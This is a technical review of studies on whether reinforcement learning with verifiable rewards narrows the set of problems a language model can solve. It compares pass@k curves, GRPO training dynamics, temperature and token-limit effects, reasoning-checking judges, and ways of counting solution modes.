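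In all three domains, the trained models led at small k, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME24, models from Oat-Zero and DAPO, two projects that specialised in hard competition problems, started far ahead of their base models but also fell behind.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, which shows how solutions are lost as training proceeds. They used 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH collection and kept 821 others for testing. They trained with GRPO, a common form of RLVR that scores each answer against other answers to the same problem.

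| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the Omni-MATH test set, with 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solves about 7 fewer problems than the base model after 150 steps and 43 fewer after 450. On MATH500, it solves 5 more after 150 steps and 4 fewer after 450, differences too small to show which model is better. Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. The last 300 steps raised pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test problems by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Over the same steps, pass@1 on the training problems rose by 16.4 points, which means much of the later improvement was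 limited to problems the model had already practised.

The choice of algorithm made a small difference. Across six algorithms, using GRPO's scores from step 150, pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test ranged from 67.0% for DAPO to 69.7% for Reinforce++. PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ finished slightly above the base model's 69.1%, and all six finished slightly above the base model on MATH500. These results fit the conclusion that a short run lowers pass@256 little or not at all and a long run can lower it by several points. That is a milder and narrower claim than the paper's summary that base models consistently overtake trained ones.

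### Which problems changed hands

Yue and colleagues list the AIME24 problems that each 7B model solved at least once. The base model solved 23 of 30, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. They also compare an instruction-tuned starting model with its RLVR version on a range of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems. The starting model solved 23. The trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model did not solve.

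Luck could explain part of this. If each model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of solving a problem on any one attempt and makes 1,024 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the base model solves it, and the same chance that only the trained model does. If four problems are each solved by only one model through luck alone, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the base model is the one that solves all four. The AIME24 list is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the drop of 43 Omni-MATH problems is much stronger evidence.

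The list of problems that a model gains through training also depends on the number of attempts. AceReason-Nemotron was trained by reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its developers reported that it solved four AIME24 problems that the starting model did not solve in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues kept sampling the starting model, it solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. Their own comparison counts four AIME24 problems as lost, but the trained model in that comparison might solve some of them with more attempts.

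### Choosing temperatures for the comparison

Yue and colleagues tested a range of temperatures and found that the base model got worse above T = 1.0, where its text became less coherent, while the trained model stayed relatively stable. They chose T = 0.6 because both models did well there.

Using the same temperature for both models may still favour one of them. At large k, 0.6 may be too low for both, and this would hurt the trained model more if, like Codex-S, it does best at a higher temperature than its starting model. At k = 1, the shared temperature could instead favour the trained model, because the base model may give its best single answers below 0.6. The gain from training would then look too large.

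In the made-up example, suppose a higher temperature lowers the trained model's success chance on type A from 90% to 80% but raises it on type B from 0.1% to 0.4%. Its pass@256 rises from 61% to 82%, which cuts the base model's lead from 38 points to 18. The curves still cross between six and seven attempts. The size of the loss can therefore change a lot even when the crossing point barely moves.

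A fair comparison would tune the temperature separately for each model at each k. Yue and colleagues did not do this, but the trained model still did worse than the base model when they raised its temperature to match the base model's entropy.

### Why rare successes become rarer

GRPO samples a group of answers to each training problem, often 8 or 16, and gives answer i the score

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

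where r_i is the answer's reward, 1 or 0. A positive score makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it scores about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

Training thus strongly reinforces a rare correct answer when the model samples it, but most groups don't contain one. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that 92.3% of groups of eight contain no correct answer when a problem's success chance is 1%, compared with 6% when it is 30%. Training for more steps only slowly improves the odds of sampling a correct answer. Yue and colleagues used 128 problems per step, so in 150 steps their model answered each of the 2,000 training problems about 77 times. A problem that stayed at 1% would have had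 a 46% chance of never producing a correct answer in those 77 attempts.

When a model becomes less likely to solve a problem that earned no reward, the cause is updates on other problems, which change the same weights, rather than the missing reward itself. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) describes a batch with one hard problem and several easier ones. All the answers to the hard problem are wrong, so the easier problems alone determine the update, which may make correct answers to the hard problem less likely. Those answers then appear in even fewer groups. Meanwhile, the easier problems produce more correct answers and earn more reward, so the process reinforces itself.

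Small groups are a necessary part of this explanation. Zhou points out that an ideal update, which knew the exact success chance p of a problem and could change that problem alone, would always raise it, to

p e^β / (p e^β + 1 − p)

where β sets the strength of the reward. If e^β is 20, a 1% chance becomes 17%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a loss from a different cause. It models RLVR as shifting probability between strategies that many problems share. Once the strategies have specialised, so that each suits some problems and not others, every update that raises pass@1 must lower the success chance on some problem. If the loss reaches the hardest problems, the curves cross.

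Yue and colleagues found some evidence that increasing the group size from 8 to 32 answers improves pass@128, although the trained model still scored below the base model. They stopped the larger-group run after 220 steps, before pass@1 had levelled off, so the shorter training may account for some of the improvement.

Evidence from individual problems is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math and sorted the MATH500 problems into bands by how often the model solved them in 256 attempts, before and after training. After training, 83.3% of the problems that the base model had solved 65 to 128 times moved into the highest band, while 16.7% of those it had solved one to four times fell to zero. But a problem whose chance of success stayed at 2 in 256 would also fall to zero in 13% of repeat tests, so chance alone could produce a drop of about this size.

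Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, found a more uneven pattern. Two AIME problems each had 14 successes in 128 attempts before RLVR. Afterwards, one had 105 and the other had none. Across the models in the study, success rates on hard problems rose on average, and the loss at large k came from 2–3% of the problems that the starting model had solved. On these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. The self-reinforcing loop can explain how a rare success disappears, but many rare successes become common instead. Yang suggests that a problem is most at risk when the model's wrong answers are already concentrated on one mistake, because training can reinforce that mistake too.

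As a remedy, Zhou also proposes keeping the model close to its base version on problems where all eight of the base model's answers are wrong. The paper reports that this raised pass@256 on Omni-MATH from 68.3% to 73.0%. Its measurements need independent confirmation, because the scores for the base model and the first ordinary GRPO run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, even though the training runs differed in length and batch size. The appendix also lists 654 lost problems among those with rare successes, which is more than the 201 it lists overall. Zhou's calculation of how often small groups miss a correct answer does not depend on these data.

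### Results from other models

Yue and colleagues note that DeepSeekMath (2024) had already reported a similar trend in one instruction-tuned model on two mathematics benchmarks. Their study extended the comparison to base models, several model families and more kinds of task.

Yang used 1,000 mathematics problems to retest four of the trained models from Yue and colleagues' study. All four models' pass@k curves crossed those of their base models, at between 25 and 74 attempts. Yang counted a crossing as established only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at a larger one, after correcting for checking many values of k. Only the 7B model met this standard, narrowly, and none did after a further correction for testing many models. The three Qwen models trailed their base models by 1.7 to 2.5 points at 128 attempts, and a test with 1,000 problems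 can easily miss a loss that small.

For a cleaner test, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with one model's training data, and allowed 32,768 tokens per answer. The table shows each trained model's lead over its starting model in percentage points. Both starting models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts |
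|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The crossings are statistically significant for both 1.5B models, while neither 7B model shows a significant loss. The token limit also affected the result. On an earlier set of problems, DeepScaleR showed a significant crossing with a limit of 32,000 tokens but none with a limit of 8,000, which cut off 31% of the starting model's answers.

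Yang's strongest evidence about a true base model comes from four GRPO runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model at every k. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a distilled model beat its base model throughout.

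*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small replication in which reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores are consistent with a test set of 30 problems, in which case the model went from solving 20 to solving 19.

RLVR can also increase the number of problems a model solves, especially where the starting model rarely succeeds. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, which most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a task outside mathematics that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. On CodeContests, whether pass@1024 rose or fell depended on whether the model was trained on mathematics alone or on a mixture of mathematics and code.

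*AuXSpec* (2026) reports an even clearer gain for a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what programs should do. At 256 attempts, the RLVR model solved 96.3% of problems, compared with 85.7% for its fine-tuned starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. With just eight attempts, it beat the starting model's score at 256. Both models used T = 0.6, so tuning the temperature might narrow the gap. Still, this result is the reverse of the AIME24 result and rests on many more problems.

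### Agent tasks

An agent must call tools in the right format and respond to their results over many turns, which base models have had little chance to practise. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether base models could still catch up with post-trained ones. It compared 14 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families, with 128 attempts per task. The base models used a simple harness consisting of a plain-text prompt and a parser that turned their text into tool calls.

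The largest loss was on WebShop, where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. The base version of Gemma-4-31B completed 87.6% of tasks at least once, and the post-trained version completed 56.0%. The post-trained version led up to about three attempts, and the base version led beyond that. Post-training made the model's behaviour more uniform across attempts. The share of tasks it completed on every attempt rose from zero to 26%, and the share it never completed rose from 12.4% to 44%.

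Oh and colleagues summarise each comparison with a "sharpening tax". They first measure how much a model gains from repeated attempts:

S(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k) / ((K − 1)(1 − pass@1))

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1. The tax is the base model's S minus the post-trained model's. At 128 attempts it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. The base model had the higher pass@128 in only 26.

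| Benchmark | Pairs with a positive tax | Pairs in which the base model had the higher pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL (tool calls over several turns) | 11 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| WebShop | 13 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| ACEBench (mostly single-turn tool use) | 12 of 14 | 12 of 14 |

The two columns differ because a model that succeeds early gains little from further attempts, which raises the tax even if the model solves more tasks. On BFCL, the post-trained Gemma-4-12B reached 74.0% at 128 attempts and its base version 47.0%, yet the tax was positive. Pass@128 is therefore the better measure of lost solutions. By that measure, the base model was ahead in 18 combinations and behind in 13, counting only differences whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Small models gained most from post-training, largely because it taught them basic skills such as writing valid tool calls.

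These results don't isolate the effect of RLVR because the developers have not fully disclosed their training recipes, which may also include supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The two versions of each model also used different prompts, and both ran at the same untuned temperature (0.4 on BFCL and 0.7 on the other benchmarks).

Oh and colleagues isolated the effect of reinforcement learning in a smaller experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with the algorithm PPO. Averaged over five runs, pass@1 rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, while pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. They also tried changing the temperature during training, raising it for puzzles the model kept failing and lowering it for those it had mastered. This should help if training loses rare successes because it seldom samples them. With this method, pass@128 was 69.7% and pass@1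 was 61.1%, both higher than with training at the usual temperature of 1.0. Training at a fixed temperature of 1.5 also raised pass@128, to 64.4%, so sampling more randomly during training may account for much of the improvement. With 64 test puzzles and uncertainties of about 10 points on each pass@128 score, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

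## Checking what a crossing does and does not show

Yue and colleagues concluded from their crossing curves that current RLVR gives a model no fundamentally new way to reason and leaves it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. They argue that if the base model solves more problems than the trained model when both get many attempts, training must have added no ability and removed some.

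That inference depends on the assumptions that a right answer means the problem was solved and that a lower total proves training added nothing new. It also depends on cut-off answers not distorting the totals, and on the training runs tested being representative of RLVR in general. Finally, k must be large enough to reveal rare abilities but small enough that success is still evidence of ability. Researchers have since tested each of these assumptions, and their results support only a weaker form of the original conclusion.

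### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right in only 0.1% of attempts but would have a 64% chance of at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts. If the base model catches up mainly through guesses like these, the crossing is weak evidence about its reasoning.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, raised this objection and proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k. It uses the usual unbiased estimator but counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. They used a second model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge the reasoning in each solution three separate times, and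 they report results requiring at least one approval, a majority, or all three.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR version. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and overtook it, as in Yue and colleagues' study. On CoT-Pass@k, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The trained model's advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, and it showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics problems with integer answers did not prepare it for Minerva's many physics problems.

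In one of their examples, the base model reached the correct answer, 480, by luck. The problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square, then placed the diagonals' crossing point on the hyperbola instead of at the origin.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a right answer, β the same chance for faulty reasoning, and q the share of attempts with correct reasoning. In a large GRPO group, attempts with correct reasoning get an average score of

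(1 − q)(α − β) / σ

and those with faulty reasoning get −q(α − β) / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With q = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the averages are about +1.46 and −0.36. Training therefore favours correct reasoning as long as it produces right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. It still rewards lucky answers, however. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most training questions correctly almost every time. On those questions, the judge typically approved the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers.

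#### What hand checks and code tests add

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand. Among problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, they counted how many had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning.

| Problem set | Starting model | RLVR model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME24, without easily guessed problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
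| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

For the AIME24 check, they first asked the base model to answer without any reasoning. They removed problems that it occasionally got right this way, which left 18 of the 30. On those 18 problems, the pass@k curves followed much the same pattern as before. (The base model's AIME24 count leaves out a seventh problem, where skipped steps made the reasoning hard to judge.)

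The GSM8K result is good evidence that the base model's rare successes on grade-school problems are usually not lucky guesses. Guessing matters most on AIME, but six problems are too few to show whether the same is true there. Five out of six is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to more than 99%.

Code is a better test, because a guess almost never passes a full set of unit tests. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing on code, so lucky answers cannot be the whole explanation. But Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of the distilled model it was trained from on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained from the same starting model, also kept its lead on the one version they tested. At large k, only the medium and hard problems separated those two models.

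#### How well the judge reads reasoning

The AIME result depends on the judge, and Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) found in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* that the judge misses many errors. They took 720 correct solutions by two Qwen3.5 models and made four damaged copies of each: one with a wrong number in the middle, one without the last quarter of the reasoning, one with a wrong final answer, and one with that wrong answer both at the end and in place of the right one throughout the reasoning.

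Wen and colleagues' judge approved 90% of the undamaged solutions and 92% of those with a wrong number in the middle. It also approved most of the solutions with wrong final answers. Two larger judges rejected more of the wrong answers but still approved nearly as many solutions with damaged reasoning as undamaged ones. Taşaltı and colleagues found that requiring approved reasoning lowered scores by an average of 19.7 points for older Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for newer ones.

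A judge that misses one altered number may still catch a rhombus treated as a square, and Wen and colleagues checked some of its rejections by hand. But part of the trained model's lead could come from neater writing. Other evidence also suggests that some correct answers are lucky. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) flags solutions whose chance of reaching the right answer jumps only late in the reasoning, and finds that they can greatly inflate pass@k on AIME 2025.

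Wen and colleagues also ran a test that does not need a judge, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on solutions from different stages of RLVR. Solutions from later stages improved it more, and those from the final model raised its pass@1 to about the level of DAPO-Qwen-32B. This shows that RLVR produced better solutions to train on, but pass@1 can rise without the model becoming able to solve any new problems.

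A base model's lead on AIME at k = 1,024 is therefore weak evidence that training removed an ability, unless someone has checked the reasoning. This objection does not apply to the crossings on code.

### Gains hidden by losses

A model that learns to solve 40 new problems and loses 150 has the same change in pass@k as one that learns none and loses 110. A drop in pass@k therefore cannot show that training added nothing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts gains and losses separately and tries to train a model without the losses.

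For a single problem, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p, the success chance per attempt, is

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

which gives the rate at which pass@k rises as p increases. For k = 256, it is enormous when p is near zero and then collapses.

| Success chance p | Pass@256 | Derivative | Gain in pass@256 if p rises by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 256 | 22.6 points |
| 0.1% | 22.6% | 198 | 17.5 points |
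| 1% | 92.4% | 20 | 1.7 points |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 0.0005 | almost none |
| 12.5% | over 99.9% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | almost none |

One correct answer in a training group of eight suggests a success rate p of about 12.5% per sample, at which pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further updates on that problem can make the model more reliable, but they also narrow its range of answers and can make it less likely to solve other problems. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. Most updates in ordinary RLVR are overtraining with respect to pass@256, even in the first pass through the data.

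Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the training set). Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on new problems from OlympiadBench and MinervaMath rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the same period, the model's accuracy on its training problems rose from 69% to 77%.

#### Problems entering and leaving

Chen and colleagues then followed 976 problems from AIME 2025, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench. The base model solved 711 within 256 attempts and failed on the other 265. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of those 265. By epoch 20 it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the original 711, a net loss of 114 problems.

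Luck accounts for some of this movement, but luck alone would produce as many gains as losses on average, so it cannot explain a net loss of 114.

The gains are harder to establish. If a problem's success chance has not changed and the two sets of attempts contain c correct answers in total, the chance that all c fall in the later set is

C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This probability is 50% for one correct answer and about 3% for five. Of the 38 problems gained, 21 had a single correct answer and only three had five or more. One of those three had at least ten, which is very hard to attribute to luck. Of the 152 problems lost, the base model had solved 32 at least five times. Ordinary training probably made some new problems solvable, but the evidence for losses is much stronger.

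#### Training only on failures

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. GRPO learns nothing from these problems, but their method gives each wrong answer a negative score, which makes the model less likely to repeat it and shifts probability to other answers, some of which may be correct.

This training raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with some correct answers could lower pass@256, and the decline tended to be larger for problems that the model already solved more often. The selection is imprecise because a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts 66% of the time, even though its pass@256 on that problem is close to 100%. Larger groups would separate the two kinds of problem better.

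They also developed a practical version that gives most weight to problems with few or no correct answers and skips those with at least four correct out of eight. On OlympiadBench, this method raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 at 78.5%, while a standard RLVR method lowered pass@256 to 68.7%. On MinervaMath, it raised pass@1 from 24.4% to 37.1% and pass@256 from 80.9% to 81.1%.

These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, with a single training run per method. A difference of 0.2 points on MinervaMath's 272 problems is less than one problem, so the practical method's result is mainly evidence that training can avoid the loss. The fall in pass@256 therefore depends on which problems the updates use, and rewarding correct answers does not inevitably cause it. Zhou recommends that researchers report the final score and the number of problems that the base model solved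 but the trained model no longer solves.

### Answers that run out of tokens

RLVR changes the length of a model's answers, which changes how many of them the token budget cuts off. A model trained with a short limit learns to finish in time, which can raise its score even if its reasoning is no better. A model trained with a long limit may start to write longer answers. If it does and is then tested with a tighter limit, it fails some problems only because its answers are cut off, which can produce a crossing or exaggerate one.

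Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measured these effects in 20 released RLVR models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each started from a model that already reasoned at length, and Yang compared the two using eight answers per problem. The method splits a change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is the gain from completing more answers within the token budget.
- Reliability is the gain from being right more often in completed answers.
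- Reach is the trained model's score on problems where the starting model completed all eight answers and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the reverse happened.

Leaving reach aside, pass@1 is the share of answers completed multiplied by the accuracy of completed answers. Suppose a model completes 60% of its answers before training and gets 70% of those right, for a pass@1 of 42%. After training, it completes 90% and gets 75% of those right, for a pass@1 of 67.5%. Of the 25.5-point gain, 22.5 points (0.30 × 0.75) come from completing more answers and 3 points (0.60 × 0.05) come from higher accuracy on completed answers.

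With budgets of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the measured change on physics problems and MATH-500. Much of the trained models' advantage disappeared when the starting models had more tokens. On one group of problems where the trained models did better at the 4,000-token limit, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on those problems.

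The results were different when Yang used the token limit from each model's training. The next table gives average gains on physics problems, in points of pass@1.

| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose starting model often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| 16 whose starting model usually finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All 20 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Reach added only 0.3 points on average, and no more than 2.1 points for any model on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. After further sampling and reading, only five still looked like real gains. In most of the others, the starting model solved the problem when given more attempts.

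This supports Yue and colleagues' view that RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. It is less informative about a crossing at k = 128 or above, because eight answers will miss most rare solutions. Reach is also a net figure, so, like pass@k, it can hide gains. The definition excludes problems that the starting model never solved if it left some of its answers unfinished. Including them would raise reach to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, a model trained with an 8,000-token limit.

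Cut-off answers can also hide a crossing, as they did for DeepScaleR at the shorter token limit. Yang recommends comparing the two models at the trained model's own token limit or above.

### Longer training and other starting models

Yue and colleagues trained their own models for at most 450 steps, so longer training might find solutions that short runs miss. NVIDIA researchers argued this in *ProRL* (2025), which reports that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and used a modified form of GRPO that limits how far the model can drift from a reference copy and periodically resets that copy so learning can continue. ProRL v2 trained for 3,000 steps.

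In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared ProRL and other trained models with their starting models problem by problem, using between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem. The problems covered mathematics, science, code, factual questions and logic puzzles. Four members of the team had also worked on ProRL.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
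| ProRL-1.5B v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

ProRL v2 lost more than three problems for each one it gained. For the 14-billion-parameter Phi model, the difference between gains and losses is small enough to be due to chance. All four models still solved at least 93% of the problems their starting models solved.

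The results varied between tasks. On a difficult graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL v1 was right in 96% of single attempts and its starting model in 12%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, including the planning task BoxNet, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On AIME 2024, ProRL solved 83.3% of problems within 8,192 attempts and the starting model solved 93.3%, a difference of three problems.

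ProRL's claim is therefore right for some tasks, but Wu and colleagues found a net loss across their benchmarks. ProRL's training was longer than Yue and colleagues' and also covered a broader range of tasks. ProRL suggests that earlier studies stopped too soon and kept to a single domain.

A further objection is that ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The comparison therefore measures what RLVR adds after distillation, not how ProRL compares with the original base model. Solving problems that the distilled model could not may still be impressive, but a method that looks new in ProRL could have come from the teacher. Wen and colleagues also found that results depended on the starting model. When they tested an RLVR model trained from a distilled one, the clear AIME advantage at large k disappeared,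 even on CoT-Pass@k.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) avoids this problem by starting from a base model with a trillion parameters. It reports that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing, and concludes that RLVR first expands what the model can do and then makes it more reliable. Part of the early rise may simply come from better answer formatting. Chen and colleagues found that their own base model scored higher when the checker accepted a correct answer in any of the boxes it had written, and suggest that formatting partly explains early RLVR gains. Even so, the *Ring-Zero* run is evidence that RLVR on a base model need not lower pass@k at large k from the start.

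#### Learning from a teacher

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an RLVR version and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model had a clearly higher pass@k than the base model at every k they tested, while the RLVR model lost its lead over the base model as k increased.

The two trained versions also learned from different data, so this comparison does not isolate the training method. Wu and colleagues ran a closer one, starting both versions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and training them on the same dataset, DeepMath-103K. With 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning kept or increased the number of problems solved on all six benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with DAPO lowered that number on four and raised it on the two AIME sets. On Minerva, DAPO led by 40.8% to 36.0% with one attempt, but fine-tuning led by 66.9% to 55.2% with 256.

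So training a model to reason does not always lower pass@k at large k. But the fine-tuned model had worked solutions to copy, while the RLVR model had to find its own. The comparison therefore reflects both the value of that extra information and the difference between the two training methods.

### How many attempts are meaningful

Saying that a model is "able to solve" a problem is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. Untruncated sampling can eventually produce any text, so if "able to solve" meant "has a chance above zero", training could neither add nor remove an ability.

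That number can determine whether an improvement looks like a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It completes all 30 about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the chance per step to 98%, the model succeeds in 55% of attempts. The base model already got each step right often, but in practice only the trained model can solve the whole problem.

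Yue and colleagues offer another reason to think that RLVR models use reasoning already present in the base model. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds the tokens of a text predictable on average. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_N, it is

exp(−(log p_1 + … + log p_N) / N)

Researchers sampled 16 answers from each model on two AIME24 problems. The RLVR model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more predictable answers.

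Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can stay low even when the model is very unlikely to produce one crucial token. If a base model gives each token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 95%, the perplexity is 1.05. If one crucial token instead has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.07, yet the model would choose that token about once in a million tries. Low perplexity therefore shows that the base model gives most of the solution's tokens a high probability, but not that it would find the solution in 1,000 attempts.

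The most useful value of k depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a model for repeated sampling should use the number of attempts they can generate and check. Someone studying what further RLVR could reinforce should use the number of answers training will sample per problem, which was about 77 in Yue and colleagues' 150-step run. A k of several hundred or a few thousand makes sense for a longer run or a search with a reliable checker, where rarer solutions could still matter.

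Short answers can be guessed, which sets a lower limit on pass@k. Random guessing would solve 12% of AIME problems within 128 attempts, so results at large k require checks of the reasoning. Code that passes thorough tests is much harder to guess, so coding problems allow many more attempts.

These results support a weaker claim than the original one, that RLVR often makes correct answers more reliable while making some problems harder to solve. In several experiments, with the sampling settings used and hundreds or thousands of attempts, more problems went from solved to unsolved than the reverse. The size of that loss depends on the starting model, the task and how the training updates are chosen.

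## Finding which ways of solving a problem disappear

A model can lose most of its ways of solving a problem without its pass@k falling. Suppose a base model has five methods for a problem and solves it with each in 10% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@16 is over 99.9%. After training, it solves the problem with one of those methods in 95% of attempts and never uses the other four. Pass@1 has risen to 95%, and pass@16 is still over 99.9%. The lost methods can still matter, because one of them might have worked on a related problem where the remaining method fails.

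To detect such losses, researchers count the distinct ways of solving the problem (solution modes) among a model's correct answers. They have to decide when two answers use the same method, and every criterion for this can give misleading results.

### Counting solution modes

For a small enough puzzle, a program can list every valid solution. Researchers can then see which solutions the model never produced and calculate solution coverage, the share of valid solutions that appear among its answers. Few real problems have solutions that can all be listed. Coverage also depends on what counts as a separate solution, since 4 × 7 + 5 and 5 + 4 × 7 could be one solution or two, and it gives a trivial variant as much weight as a new idea.

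Without a complete list of the ways to solve a problem, researchers usually cluster the answers they have sampled. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers per problem and grouped those that shared enough short sequences of characters. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of clusters among both wrong and correct answers, while supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning added clusters of correct ones. Some of the new clusters may differ only in wording. The increase after fine-tuning could also come from having more correct answers to cluster, but that wouldn't explain the fall after reinforcement learning, which usually produces more correct answers too.

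*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested measures of this kind against human judgement. Seventeen annotators judged whether the two correct solutions in each of 80 pairs used the same approach. Measures based on wording or on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) often did not match their judgements. Small changes, such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, could make two solutions with the same approach score as less similar than two with different approaches. GPT-5.2 did better as a judge, matching the human labels on 85% of pairs, while the annotators agreed with each other on 80%.

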